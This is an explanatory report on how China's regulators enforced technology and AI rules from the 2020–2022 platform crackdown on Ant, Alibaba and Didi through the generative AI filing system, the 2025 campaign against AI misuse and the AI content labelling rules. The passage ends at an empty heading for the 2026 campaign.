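# Enforcement of China's technology and AI rules since 2020: from the platform crackdown to support for AI development

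## The regulators, their penalties and the 2020–2022 crackdown on platforms

Several state bodies, each enforcing its own laws, regulate China's internet companies and now its artificial intelligence (AI) services. Between late 2020 and 2022, in what observers call the platform crackdown, they investigated, fined or suspended many of the country's largest online platforms, such as marketplaces, payment apps and ride-hailing services. From 2023 the government put AI development first and softened its draft rules for generative AI, which produces text, images or sound. But in 2025 and 2026 the internet regulator ran growing campaigns against AI misuse. It is hard to tell whether enforcement as a whole has eased since the crackdown, partly because nearly all the figures come from the regulators themselves, and partly because the crackdown relied mostly on competition, financial and data law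 and hardly at all on AI rules.

### Three regulators and their measures

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is the national internet regulator, and it writes and enforces most of the country's AI rules. It started out managing online content and took on cybersecurity, data and algorithms during the crackdown. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) describes how it displaced the science ministry as the dominant agency in the field. Local offices do much of the everyday work. Under the CAC's draft enforcement procedures, which Horsley (2022) put into English in *Translation*, offices at city level and below handle cases in their own area, provincial offices take major and complex cases, and the national office takes those of national scope.

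The State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR) enforces competition law. The People's Bank of China, the central bank, oversees payments and credit. During the crackdown, it acted with the banking, securities and foreign-exchange regulators.

All of these regulators can begin with a regulatory talk, a summons at which officials tell a company what to correct, often before or instead of a formal penalty. The regulator then usually orders corrections, known as rectification, and checks them. *Translation* (Webster, 2022) gives a CAC official's list of the agency's further measures: warnings, public criticism, fines, suspension of a business, removal of apps from app stores, closure of websites and action against responsible individuals. A talk can do a company more harm than a formal penalty. One talk stopped Ant Group's share sale, which would have been the largest in history, whereas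 a fine can be a relief because it closes a case. Under the draft procedures that Horsley translated, officials do not penalize a first offender who did little harm and promptly put it right.

Enforcement intensity has three parts: how many parties regulators act against, how severe the penalties are, and how large the targets are. These can change independently. If a regulator acted against ten times as many small websites as before but no large companies, observers could disagree about whether enforcement had tightened or eased.

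### Ant Group

Ant runs Alipay, the world's largest digital payments platform, arranges consumer loans, and sells insurance and investment products. Jack Ma founded both Ant and its affiliate, the e-commerce company Alibaba. Ant planned to list its shares in Shanghai and Hong Kong on 5 November 2020, in a sale that Bloomberg put at $35 billion and Reuters at $37 billion. Ma had recently criticised China's regulatory system in a speech. On 2 November the central bank and three other financial regulators summoned Ma to a joint meeting, which Fortune (2020) called rare, and the next day the Shanghai exchange suspended the listing.

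The Shanghai Stock Exchange's *Decision to Suspend the Listing of Ant Group Co., Ltd* (2020) cites two listing rules and states that, after the talk and a change in the regulatory environment for financial technology, Ant "may no longer meet the conditions for offering and listing". The exchange did not accuse Ant of breaking any law. Two days later, Ant and its underwriters announced that they were suspending the sale and would refund investors. The exchange's *Q&A on the Suspension of IPO by Ant Group Co., Ltd* (2021) describes this as a decision by the company and its underwriters, which the exchange respected.

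The accusations came at a second talk on 26 December. In the People's Bank of China's *PBC Deputy Governor Pan Gongsheng Answers Press Questions on Regulatory Talks*, Pan accused Ant of poor corporate governance, defying compliance requirements, regulatory arbitrage (doing a bank's business under the lighter rules for a technology company), excluding rivals and harming consumers. By April 2021 Ant and the regulators had a rectification plan, which Pan described in a statement published in English as Caixin's *PBOC Q&A* (2021). Ant would separate its lending products from the Alipay payment service, bring its handling of personal credit data under the licensing rules, and shrink its large money-market fund, Yu'e Bao. It would also apply to become a financial holding company, the step that mattered most for its business model because it would bring Ant under capital requirements similar to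 a bank's.

The Ant case closed on 7 July 2023 with a penalty of 7.12 billion yuan ($984 million). The central bank found that Ant had broken laws on corporate governance and consumer protection and had taken part in business reserved for banks and insurers, according to a Reuters report carried by Insurance Journal, *China Ends Ant Group’s Regulatory Revamp With Fine of $984M* (2023). Part of the sum was confiscated illegal income rather than a fine, as Hong Kong Free Press (2023) noted. It is unclear how the regulators arrived at the figure. Reuters' sources had at different times given figures of about 5 billion yuan and at least 8 billion. Ma had by then agreed to give up control of the company.

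Ant's loss in value was more than two hundred times the penalty, though a weaker economy surely explains some of it. Investors valued the company at 2.1 trillion yuan on the eve of the listing and at 567.1 billion in 2023, according to *蚂蚁分拆融资启幕*, an August 2026 article in the business magazine Caijing (财经杂志). Ant did not raise outside capital again until July 2026, when its Singapore-based payments arm raised about $1.2 billion, according to Xinhua's *Ant International raises 1.2 bln USD for global expansion* (2026).

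### Alibaba

SAMR officials raided Alibaba on 24 December 2020, two days before Ant's second talk. The case concerned "choose one of two", an old complaint in Chinese e-commerce. Since 2015 Alibaba had forbidden merchants on its platform to open shops or join promotions on rival platforms. On 10 April 2021 SAMR ordered the company to stop and fined it 18.228 billion yuan (about $2.79 billion), or 4% of its 2019 sales in China. Xinhua's official account, *China's top market regulator imposes penalty on Alibaba Group over monopoly conduct* (2021), mentions that Alibaba used data and algorithms to make merchants comply, but the offence was abuse of a dominant position under Article 17 of the Anti-Monopoly Law.

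That law allows fines of up to 10% of annual sales, as Oxford Law Blogs (2021) noted, so SAMR fined the company well below the maximum. Even so, the law firm Han Kun thought the fine was probably the largest administrative penalty in any Chinese industry, and compared it with the previous antitrust record of 6.088 billion yuan, set in 2015.

Along with the fine, SAMR sent Alibaba a letter of administrative guidance, the first such letter it had published under the competition law, according to the law firm Slaughter and May. The letter required Alibaba to carry out a full rectification and report on its compliance for three years. On 30 August 2024, after more than three years of supervision, SAMR declared the rectification complete (Global Times, *Alibaba completes rectification under guidance of top market regulator*, 2024).

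### Didi

Didi, the country's dominant ride-hailing company, listed in New York at the end of June 2021 and raised more than $4 billion. Sources later told Reuters that it had gone ahead against the CAC's wishes. On 2 July, two days after the listing, the CAC's Cybersecurity Review Office opened a national security review of Didi and stopped it from registering new users. DigiChina's *Translation* (2021) gives the notice in English. The accompanying commentary suggests that the procedure was a poor fit, because the CAC had written it mainly for purchases of network equipment by operators of critical infrastructure and a review would normally end within 45 days.

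On 4 July the CAC ordered app stores to remove Didi's main app, this time for illegally collecting personal information. It was unclear whether the order was connected to the review, according to the law blog Inside Privacy. Five days later regulators ordered the removal of 25 more apps linked to the company, Lawfare reported. Existing users could still book rides, but Didi could not replace those it lost. Its market share fell from 90% before the clampdown to 70% between March and August 2022, according to Caixin's *Didi Gets Green Light to Sign Up New Users* (2023). Didi left the New York exchange in June 2022.

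On 21 July 2022, the CAC fined Didi 8.026 billion yuan ($1.2 billion) and its chief executive, Cheng Wei, and president, Jean Liu, 1 million yuan each. The agency listed 16 violations in unusual detail. Didi had taken almost 12 million screenshots from users' photo albums, collected 107 million items of passengers' facial recognition data without sufficient need, and stored 57.8 million drivers' identity numbers in plain text. The CAC also cited data activities that seriously affected national security, but did not disclose what they were. Outsiders therefore cannot judge how much of the penalty was for the published violations, the secret ones, or Didi's defiant stock listing, which the CAC did not mention.

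The CAC fined Didi under the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law, although the last two took effect in September and November 2021, after the review had begun. A CAC official anticipated this objection by describing the misconduct as continuous from June 2015 to the day of the decision. The timing mattered for the amount because the maximum fine of 5% of annual revenue comes from the Personal Information Protection Law. Morgan Lewis' *Cyberspace Administration of China Issues Statement on Didi’s $1.2B Fines* (2022) puts the fine at more than 4% of annual revenue, close to that maximum.

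Didi resumed registering users on 16 January 2023, with the review office's approval, and its app was back in some Android stores the next day (Reuters, *Didi's China ride-hailing app back on some app stores*, 2023).

### Old laws first, AI rules later

| Company | Lead regulator | Main legal basis | Financial penalty | Case opened and closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant Group | Central bank, with other financial regulators | Listing rules, then financial and consumer protection law | 7.12 billion yuan | November 2020 to July 2023 |
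| Alibaba | SAMR | Anti-Monopoly Law | 18.228 billion yuan | December 2020 to August 2024 |
| Didi | CAC | Cybersecurity, data security and personal information laws | 8.026 billion yuan | July 2021 to January 2023 |

No AI rule appears in the table, and for most of the period none was in force. The CAC's regulation on recommendation algorithms, the software that decides which posts, videos or goods a user sees, took effect in March 2022, sixteen months after Ant's failed listing. The CAC fined Didi four months later but did not cite the regulation in its decision. The regulation on deep synthesis, the official term for deepfakes and similar generated media, took effect in January 2023, the month Didi's app returned.

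The algorithm rules required platforms to disclose more about their systems, give users some control over personalisation and promote "positive energy", a party phrase for uplifting and loyal content. The deep synthesis rules required labels on AI-generated content and real-name registration for users of deepfake services. Singer and Sheehan found a few practical effects, such as a switch that lets users turn recommendations off, but judged many other provisions too vague to enforce. The more lasting result was the algorithm rules' requirement that companies register their systems with the CAC, a process known as filing. The agency later adapted this process for generative AI under its Interim Measures of 2023. The crackdown years therefore left China with an administrative system for regulating AI, but the heavy penalties of those years are a poor guide to how the CAC would use it.

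### What the crackdown cost

The most quoted estimate of the crackdown's cost is a loss of about $1.1 trillion in the combined Hong Kong market value of Alibaba, Tencent, Meituan, Baidu and JD.com after November 2020, reported in Inquirer's *Beijing's regulatory crackdown wipes $1.1 trillion off Chinese Big Tech*. The three penalties in the table total about $5 billion, less than 0.5% of that loss. If the crackdown caused even a small part of the loss, investors feared much more than the fines.

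It is unclear how much of the loss the crackdown caused. Shares also fell because the economy was slowing, revenue growth was weak and Chinese companies faced possible removal from American exchanges. The Citizen listed these factors alongside regulation when it reported an even larger loss of $2.1 trillion across Hong Kong's main technology index. Event studies, which measure how prices move in the days around an announcement, provide narrower evidence. *Impact of Antitrust Regulations on Firm Market Value* (2025) found that share prices reacted more strongly to Chinese antitrust legislation than to European or American legislation. It interprets this as a sign that investors expect the Chinese authority to have more discretion in using its powers.

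*When Platform Antitrust Chills Entrepreneurship*, by Rong, Sokol and colleagues, gives a more careful estimate of the effect on start-ups. It studies the antitrust guidelines for platforms that SAMR issued on 7 February 2021. Supporters of such rules generally hope that restraining large companies will make room for new ones. The paper tests this with data on venture investment and new firms in 168 industries from 2020 to 2022. Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance, JD, Meituan or Didi had been significantly active in 41 of these industries before the guidelines, and the other 127 served as a comparison group. The method, difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in the comparison group from the change in the exposed industries over the same months. The difference is the effect of the policy, provided the two groups would otherwise have moved in parallel.

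Monthly investments in the exposed industries fell by 22.66% relative to the comparison group, and the entry of new firms fell by 17.37%. Most of the decline was in early-stage funding. Founders who did start companies tended to avoid business models like those of the big platforms. The published version, *Antitrust Platform Regulation and Entrepreneurship*, concludes that the guidelines weakened entrepreneurship in these markets when they should have strengthened it.

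The result is evidence against the hope that a crackdown makes room for newcomers, at least within two years. It is less clear that the guidelines themselves were the cause. They came three months after Ant's failed listing, two months before Alibaba's fine and five before the Didi review, and these actions hit the same companies whose presence defines an industry as exposed. The estimate therefore probably reflects the combined effect of the crackdown. It also measures investment in platform industries relative to others. Rong and colleagues do not think that investors simply moved their money abroad, but any money that moved from platform industries to others within China would widen the measured gap by more than it lowered total investment.

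### How far three cases reach

The cases are strong evidence on two parts of enforcement intensity: the targets were among the largest private companies in China, and the penalties were severe. Alibaba's penalty was about two fifths of the legal maximum, and Didi's was more than four fifths. In the period before these penalties, platforms had faced no major antitrust cases, according to City University of Hong Kong.

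The three famous cases are nearly useless for estimating the number of enforcement actions. National bodies ran all three, whereas the CAC's local offices handle ordinary cases. Regulators also choose which cases to publicise, and cases published as deterrents are not a random sample. In the Didi statement, the CAC's official promised to expose more typical cases to "let each case be a warning". Even among large companies, the famous cases are a minority. *Rectification of financial businesses of 14 platforms including Ant Group basically completed* (Global Times, 2023) reports a central bank official's statement in January 2023 that the financial businesses of 14 platforms, including Ant, had been through rectification since November 2020.

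It is also unclear whether the crackdown has ended. The July 2023 announcement that most of the outstanding problems were solved and that "normalised" supervision would follow came from the financial regulators and concerned the platforms' financial businesses. When the central bank first signalled an end that January, the research institute MERICS noted that the CAC had so far kept quiet. A lack of billion-dollar fines in later years could mean that regulators relented, that the large companies now obey, or that enforcement has moved to local offices and to targets too small for a news agency to follow. The main evidence for such enforcement is the CAC's own yearly totals.

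## How the rules for generative AI were softened and approvals sped up, 2023–2025

The CAC published a draft of China's first rules for generative AI on 11 April 2023, while the central bank was still settling Ant's penalty. On 10 July, the CAC and six other government bodies issued the final Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which have been in force since 15 August 2023. The final text is milder than the draft on most of the points that worried developers.

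### A weak economy and a technological shock

The American company OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Chinese officials could see that their own developers had fallen behind. A month earlier, the United States had restricted exports of the advanced chips needed to train large models. Singer and Sheehan write that the restrictions turned out to do modest damage because Chinese companies had stockpiled chips and Nvidia designed new ones that complied with the rules, but nobody knew this at the time. China's economy grew by only 3.1% in 2022, its second-lowest rate in at least forty years. Youth unemployment reached 21.3% in June 2023, and the government then temporarily stopped publishing the figure.

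Singer and Sheehan argue that these pressures made the leadership willing to give up some control. This plausibly explains the general direction but not the timing. ChatGPT, the chip restrictions and the slump of 2022 all came before the April draft, yet that draft was strict. The text changed during the next three months, when companies, scholars and other ministries gave their views.

### The two texts compared

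The table compares the draft, *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)*, translated by Huang, Toner and colleagues (2023), with the final text in AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023).

| Subject | Draft, April 2023 | Interim Measures, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Provider must "be able to ensure" that data are true, accurate, objective and diverse | Provider must take "effective measures" to improve these qualities |
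| Research and internal use | Arguably covered | Excluded, if the public gets no service |
| Faulty output | Retrain the model within three months to prevent a repeat | Stop and remove promptly, correct the model and report to the authorities; no deadline |
| Security assessment | Every service offered to the public | Services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people |
| Penalties where no other law provides one | Warning or correction order; in serious cases suspension or termination, plus a fine of 10,000–100,000 yuan | Warning or correction order; in serious cases suspension |
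| Political content | Must reflect core socialist values | Must uphold core socialist values |

The change to the training-data clause mattered most. Developers collect much of their data from the internet and cannot check every page, so the draft would have put practically all of them in breach immediately. According to Sun and Zeng in *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, a provider now has to make an effort to comply but need not guarantee the result.

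The draft's clause on core socialist values covers what a model generates. Its data clauses concern accuracy, copyright, personal information, compliance with existing laws and any further requirements the CAC might add. *Move fast, but obey the rules* (2026), a New York Times article carried by The Star, describes a stricter draft, in which all training data would have had to reflect those values. According to the article, this would have set companies back by months because early Chinese models built on foreign ones trained on sites such as Reddit and Wikipedia.

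The draft's second article was ambiguous about whether the rules covered pure research. Huang and colleagues translate it as covering research, development and use, as well as services to the public, but the Chinese can equally mean that the rules apply only to those who develop or use generative AI to serve the public. The final text removes this ambiguity, so a bank, for example, can build a chatbot for its own staff without coming under the Interim Measures.

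You Chuanman, a regulation scholar in Shenzhen, told BNN Bloomberg (2023) that a fixed three-month deadline "could be a daunting challenge". Providers must still correct their models, though, and they have a new duty to report illegal content to the authorities.

Several of the other concessions were smaller than they look. The deleted fine was at most about $14,000 and applied only where no other law provided a penalty. Both versions refer violations first to the three cybersecurity and data laws under which the CAC had fined Didi, so the maximum penalty for a large company hardly changed.

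The narrower security assessment, which Teng (2023) called a step back from the draft, has also made little difference in practice. Regulators have never defined which services can influence public opinion. They apply the requirement to all AI services open to the public, according to *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance Through Comparative Analysis* (Pi, Li and Singh, 2026).

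Library of Congress' *China* (2023) lists two further deletions: the provider's responsibility for the lawfulness of its data sources, and its duty to make users register under their real names. But the final text still required data and models to come from lawful sources, and the deep synthesis rules still required real-name registration. Sun and Zeng found that the final version also dropped the ban on profiling users based on what they type, which was a more substantial deletion.

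The political requirements hardly changed. Content that incites subversion or separatism remained forbidden, and the final version of the rules extends the prohibition to users as well as providers. It also lets the CAC have foreign services blocked if they break Chinese rules.

### Who pressed for the changes

Chinese scholars held roundtables and published articles proposing specific amendments. *Navigating China’s regulatory approach to generative artificial intelligence and large language models* (Zou and Zhang, 2025) cites the jurist Wang Liming, who argued that China's greatest danger was falling behind technologically. Baidu, which had released its chatbot Ernie Bot to invited users a month before the draft, lobbied quietly for similar changes, according to Singer and Sheehan. Sun and Zeng also list Xiaomi, SenseTime, YITU, Megvii, CloudWalk and research institutes attached to the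 industry ministry among the organizations that gave feedback.

The evidence that this feedback caused the changes is circumstantial, since the CAC did not explain its edits. The consultation closed on 10 May, and the CAC approved a final version internally only 13 days later, on 23 May. It published the text, with the signatures of the other bodies, almost seven weeks after that.

The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state's economic planning agency, signed the final generative AI rules, though it had not signed the rules on recommendation algorithms or deep synthesis. Its signature gave a body responsible for growth a formal part in regulating AI. The NDRC signed second, after the CAC and ahead of five others. Singer and Sheehan take this as a sign of its growing influence, because the order of signatures in China partly reflects bureaucratic rank. The order alone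 is weak evidence, and less telling than the fact that the NDRC signed at all, because the ministries appear in the order in which the State Council, China's cabinet, normally lists them, which puts the NDRC before the rest. The final text also has new articles on promoting development, including one on sharing computing power, which The China Project's *China sets restrictions on generative AI, but leaves room for innovation* connects to the shortage of chips.

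### How a service gets approved

The CAC's "filing" procedure for generative AI works like a licence, although the word "filing" implies simple notification. Pi and colleagues describe it as approval before market entry, and a company that skips it risks removal from app stores and penalties.

A company that offers its own model to the public must file. A company whose product directly calls a model that has already completed filing only has to register with the local CAC office, a simpler process with no substantive review beforehand.

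The company then assesses its own model against a security standard. TC260, the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards, issued the first version, TC260-003, in February 2024. The company must prepare a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, put at least 1,000 of them to the model, and get acceptable answers to at least 90%. It also needs two smaller banks, of at least 500 questions each, to test when the model refuses. The model must refuse at least 95% of a sample from one bank, which contains questions it should not answer. It may refuse no more than 5% of the questions from the other, which includes ordinary questions about China's political system, history and culture, so a company cannot pass by making its chatbot refuse everything that touches on politics.

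Next, the company submits the assessment with its rules for data annotation, its list of blocked keywords and its test questions. It goes through repeated consultations and further tests with the local CAC office, in person and online. Pi and colleagues found no explicit legal basis for this stage. They also doubt whether officials can fully verify such detailed submissions. Singer and Sheehan report that specialised CAC teams have audited models, focusing on how often the models respond appropriately to politically sensitive questions.

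If the service passes, the national CAC completes the filing, issues a number and adds the service to one of its periodic public lists. The provider must display the model's name and number to users and report any change to the filed information within ten working days.

### What the filing numbers measure

Eleven companies had reportedly received approval by 4 September 2023, less than three weeks after the Interim Measures took effect. The number of approvals has risen every year since.

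| Period | Services filed | Average per month |
|---|---|---|
| From 15 August 2023 | 64 | 14 |
| 2024 | 238 | 20 |
| 2025 | 446 | 37 |
| January–October 2026 | 497 | 50 |

The first two counts come from Singer and Sheehan, and the third from MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). The last is the latest official total minus MLex's total of 748 at the end of 2025. The official total, 1,245 services by 31 October 2026, comes from the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). A much larger figure that also circulates, 5,822 registered algorithms in November 2025, comes from the separate algorithm register, which includes recommendation systems and other software.

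The table shows that the CAC approves more services than it used to, but not whether it approves each one faster or more leniently. The agency does not publish how many companies apply, how many fail or how long they wait. For example, approvals would triple if applications tripled and the pass rate stayed the same.

Applications probably did grow. Local governments reward filing. Shenzhen offers up to 1 million yuan for each registered algorithm, and Beijing's municipal government, in *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide in Both AI Model Registration Quantity* (2026), presents the city's more than 200 filed models as an economic achievement. Companies have also had time to learn what the CAC wants, and since 2024 they have had pass marks to meet. Singer and Sheehan see the rising approvals partly as a sign that the government is confident it can control what the models produce. On that reading,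 the CAC approves more services because more of them comply.

Singer and Sheehan also suggest why officials might really have relaxed. A chatbot's unapproved remark about Taiwan reaches one user, whereas a social media post can reach millions, so officials could tolerate an occasional failure. The published standards, however, show no easing of the requirements. A national standard on the same subject followed in 2025, and companies now treat it as the benchmark for filing.

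The lighter registration route is the clearest easing of procedure. Local offices had registered 435 applications by the end of 2025 and 955 by the end of October 2026. Their developers avoid a full review, although the underlying model has been through one. Companies still find the whole system burdensome. When the AI developer Zhipu listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, it warned investors about the cost of complying with half a dozen or more AI regulations and said it could not promise that regulators would always find it compliant.

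### AI Plus, the entrepreneurs' meeting and the missing AI law

State support became more visible from 2024. The AI Plus programme is meant to spread AI through traditional industries and public services. In mid-2025, Singer and Sheehan called it a "policy meme", a slogan that helps officials mobilise money but does not assign tasks to ministries. Local governments set more specific targets and subsidies. Liaoning province set a target of 100 billion yuan for its AI industry by 2027. In Shanghai, companies can apply for vouchers to help pay for rented computing power, training data and the use of other companies' models, under the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization's *上海市经济信息化委关于组织2026年度上海市“模塑申城”工程相关补贴申报工作的通知* (2026). These subsidies are evidence of support for the industry, but a government can subsidise AI use and still strictly police what AI systems produce.

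On 17 February 2025 President Xi Jinping met leading private entrepreneurs in Beijing. Jack Ma attended, more than four years after regulators stopped Ant's listing. So did Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, whose R1 model had just brought a Chinese company to the technological frontier. The invitations signalled to investors that the leadership wanted private technology companies to succeed, but they did not mean it would leave those companies alone. According to Singer and Sheehan, provincial officials reportedly began screening investors before they could meet DeepSeek's management, and some employees reportedly had to hand in their passports.

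Progress on a general AI law has been slow. The State Council put one on its legislative plan in June 2023, but the government then chose to amend its existing rules step by step. Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University told the New York Times that China did not want strict legislation to harm companies' incentives to innovate. On 31 July 2026 an NDRC spokesperson promised to speed up work on the law, according to IT之家's *国家发改委：将加快《人工智能法》立法进程* (2026). Xinhua's account of the national legislature's session in late August mentions no AI bill. Chinese laws normally need three readings at separate sessions, so the country still had no AI law in late 2026, and the CAC's 2023 Interim Measures remained the main rules for generative AI.

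## The 2025 campaign against AI misuse, the labelling rules and enforcement through 2026

The CAC enforces its AI rules partly through a yearly series of campaigns called Qinglang ("Clear and Bright"), in which local offices and platforms work on one online problem after another, spending weeks or months on each. China Daily (2025) reported that on 21 February 2025, four days after Xi met the entrepreneurs, the agency made AI misuse a central focus of that year's series.

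### The 2025 campaign

The AI campaign began on 30 April 2025 and was planned to last three months. Wininger's *China Launches Special Campaign* gives the CAC's list of targets in English. The first phase mainly targeted AI products and the people who make or sell them. Local offices looked for services that had skipped filing or registration, tools that clone faces or voices without consent, and "one-click undressing" tools, which turn a photo of a clothed person into a fake nude. Other targets were tutorials for such tools, unlawfully obtained training data, weak content review, missing labels, and chatbots that gave unsafe medical or financial advice. The second phase targeted uses of AI such as spreading rumours, making pornography, impersonating others, harming minors and running fake accounts in bulk.

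The CAC published first-phase results on 20 June. Officials had dealt with more than 3,500 AI products, removed more than 960,000 items of content and shut down more than 3,700 accounts, according to Xinhua's *China has dealt with over 3,500 non-compliant AI products since April* (2025). The products included web applications, mini-programs (small apps that run inside a larger one) and AI agents, a term that in China covers chatbots customised for a task or character.

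These units are imprecise. Jiang (2025), in *Cyberspace body handles over 3,500 violations involving AI-related products*, counts violations where Xinhua counts products, and writes that the CAC "handled" the accounts. The usual Chinese verb, *chuzhi*, covers both muting an account and closing it, so far fewer than 3,700 accounts may have been permanently closed.

Shanghai's office said platforms there had removed more than 820,000 posts and about 2,700 agents since late April and penalised more than 1,400 accounts, TechNode reported. If the national totals cover the same weeks and include these figures, Shanghai accounted for about 85% of the removed content and three quarters of the products. Only three services in the city faced penalties for failing to meet registration requirements. The campaign there seems to have consisted mostly of platforms removing posts and agents on the regulator's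 instructions.

Platforms in Zhejiang, Alibaba's home province, blocked or cleared more than 25.5 million items and user queries, according to Jiang. That is over 26 times the national figure for removed content, so the two figures must count different things. The Zhejiang figure includes intercepted queries, and one user can produce many. Beijing's office said it had handled 26 reports of AI misuse through a new reporting channel.

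An ordinary target was an AI app in Guangdong that produced vulgar audio and text. Inspectors visited the company and found its review system inadequate. The provincial office removed the app and gave the operator a warning, according to MLex's *China's Guangdong province pulls AI app, tightens Internet enforcement in Q2* (2025).

In May 2025 a different body, the National Cybersecurity Information Center, named 35 apps for collecting personal data beyond what users had authorised or what the service needed. According to OECD's *35 AI Chat Apps, Including Zhipu Qingyan and Kimi*, they included Kimi and Qingyan, the chatbots of the better-known AI developers Moonshot and Zhipu. As in the Didi case, the alleged offence concerned personal data rather than AI-generated content.

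The CAC does not appear to have published national results for the second phase of the 2025 campaign. By the time that phase was due to end, companies were preparing for new labelling rules.

### One video under the Labelling Measures

The CAC and three other government bodies issued the Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content (the Labelling Measures) in March 2025, and they took effect on 1 September. The deep synthesis rules already required labels, but the new measures set out each party's duties. They are available in English as AGORA's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025).

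If someone uses an AI tool to make a video of a flood that never happened, the company behind the tool must add an explicit label, a notice that viewers can see or hear, to the opening screen or around the player. If the user downloads the video, the file must also contain an explicit label. The company must also add an implicit label, which is data embedded in the file that marks the content as AI-generated, identifies the company and gives a reference number. The Measures encourage digital watermarks but do not require them.

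The user may ask for a copy without the explicit label. The company can supply one if its user agreement makes clear that the user is now responsible for labelling the video. The company must also keep a log for at least six months.

When the user posts the video, they must declare that it is AI-generated and use the platform's labelling function. The platform checks the file for an implicit label. If it finds one, it must tell viewers that the video is AI-generated. If it finds none but the user has declared the video AI-generated, it must tell viewers that the video may be AI-generated. If there is no implicit label or declaration but the platform detects a visible label or other traces of AI, it must mark the video as suspected AI content. In each case the platform adds its own name or code to the file.

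When app stores review an app for listing, they must ask whether it offers generative AI and, if so, check its labelling materials. The company behind the app must also submit such materials when it files its algorithm with the CAC.

The labelling system is weakest against users who set out to deceive by removing the implicit label and not declaring that the content is AI-generated. The Measures forbid this, but a platform can then identify the content only by detecting traces of AI in it. Yu Yonghe, head of the CAC's network technology bureau, writes in an article translated by Geopolitechs as *CAC Tech Bureau Head on China's AI-Generated Content Labeling Rules* that the CAC did not make such detection mandatory because platforms' technical abilities are limited. Each file also records only the last platform that carried it, a limit meant to save costs.

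Yu reports high compliance. In the first four months, Doubao, DeepSeek and other major AI tools labelled more than 150 billion pieces of content, while Douyin, Bilibili and other platforms added notices to more than 220 million. Most chatbot answers never leave the chat, so the gap between these figures does not mean that platforms missed the rest. But neither figure shows how many AI-generated posts had no label, which is needed to measure compliance. In an official survey a month after the rules took effect, 76.4% of respondents said they had noticed more labels.

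The Labelling Measures contain no penalties of their own. Article 13 leaves punishment to other laws and rules, the most important of which is the Cybersecurity Law.

### Higher fines under the Cybersecurity Law

China's legislature amended the Cybersecurity Law in October 2025, effective 1 January 2026. A new Article 20 commits the state to supporting AI research, training data and computing power, and to strengthening risk monitoring and safety supervision. The amendment affects enforcement mainly through its new fines. The table shows the fines for a company that fails to stop illegal information from spreading, as set out in Greenberg Traurig's *China’s Amended Cybersecurity Law Takes Effect*.

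| Breach | Before 2026 | Since January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| First breach | No fine; warning, correction order and loss of illegal earnings | 50,000–500,000 yuan |
| Refusal to correct, or serious case | 100,000–500,000 yuan | 500,000–2 million yuan |
| Particularly serious consequences | No separate level | 2–10 million yuan |

Under the amended Cybersecurity Law, regulators can now fine a company without first ordering a correction and waiting to see whether it complies. The maximum fine for a responsible individual rose from 100,000 to 1 million yuan. According to the English text in Geopolitechs' *After Ten Years, China Amended its Cybersecurity Law*, these penalties also apply to app stores that neglect their security duties, and regulators can close apps as well as websites. The Library of Congress says the law now covers any conduct abroad that harms China's cybersecurity, where it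 previously covered only harm to critical infrastructure.

The amendment leaves officials plenty of room for leniency. Its new Article 73 confirms that China's general rules on reduced or waived penalties apply. Even the new maximum fine is small for a large platform, since Didi's was about 800 times as high. It is also unclear whether a missing label is enough to trigger the fines in the table, which are for failing to stop illegal information. A harmless video without a label may not count as illegal information.

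### Penalties for missing labels

On 25 November 2025, less than three months after the Labelling Measures took effect, the CAC announced action against a group of apps. Some AI tools had left out explicit or implicit labels, or exported files without them. Some platforms had not checked files for implicit labels or had given users no way to declare AI content. The CAC's measures included regulatory talks, deadlines for fixing the problems and removal from app stores, according to Bird & Bird's *China TMT*.

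In February 2026 the CAC turned to people who post unlabelled AI content, announcing penalties against 13,421 accounts and the removal of more than 543,000 items, TechNode reported. The violations it described were fabricated stories, impersonations of public figures and invented incidents. These are all deceptive as well as unlabelled, so the action is poor evidence of how the CAC treats someone who forgets to label a harmless clip.

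On 28 April, the CAC named the first well-known company, ByteDance, which owns Douyin and TikTok. It announced that three ByteDance products had failed to label AI content effectively: the video editor Jianying (the Chinese version of CapCut), the image and video generator Jimeng AI, and Maoxiang, an app for chatting with AI characters. The CAC cited the Cybersecurity Law, the Interim Measures and the Labelling Measures, according to TechNode's *China penalizes AI platforms over failure to label AI generated content* (2026).

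Local offices summoned the operators, ordered them to correct the failures, issued warnings and imposed "strict penalties on responsible personnel" (Jiang, *China regulator flags AI labeling failures at ByteDance apps*, 2026). The CAC gave no details of these penalties (Reuters, *China’s cyberspace regulator warns ByteDance apps, website over AI-content labelling*, 2026). In the Didi case, it had published the exact fines for the company and two executives. It may have published no figures for ByteDance because there was no large fine, but that is a guess. ByteDance is as large as the companies targeted in the platform crackdown, but the known measures were far milder.

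SAMR has disclosed more about the size of its fines. In October 2025 it published two cases of false advertising involving AI, summarised in the September–October issue of Bird & Bird's *China TMT*. SAMR fined one company 1.2 million yuan for running medical device advertisements that lacked approval and featured AI-generated "inheritors" of an ancient remedy. It fined a second company 200,000 yuan for using an AI imitation of a famous host to sell ordinary food as a treatment. The first fine was more than twice the maximum that the Cybersecurity Law then allowed for failing to stop illegal information, although it was also for the lack of approval.

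The CAC's parallel drive on short-video labels has produced much larger totals, but most of this should not count as AI enforcement, because the drive covers staged videos of every kind. Published examples included supposed delivery riders taking their children to work and actors performing quarrels between mothers-in-law and daughters-in-law. From January to mid-May 2026, the CAC removed more than 520,000 short videos and penalised over 68,000 accounts, according to Yicai Global (2026). Over roughly the next two months, platforms removed another 241,000 videos, acted against 21,000 accounts and corrected or added labels 1.275 million times, Science and Technology Daily (2026) reported.

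### The 2026 campaign

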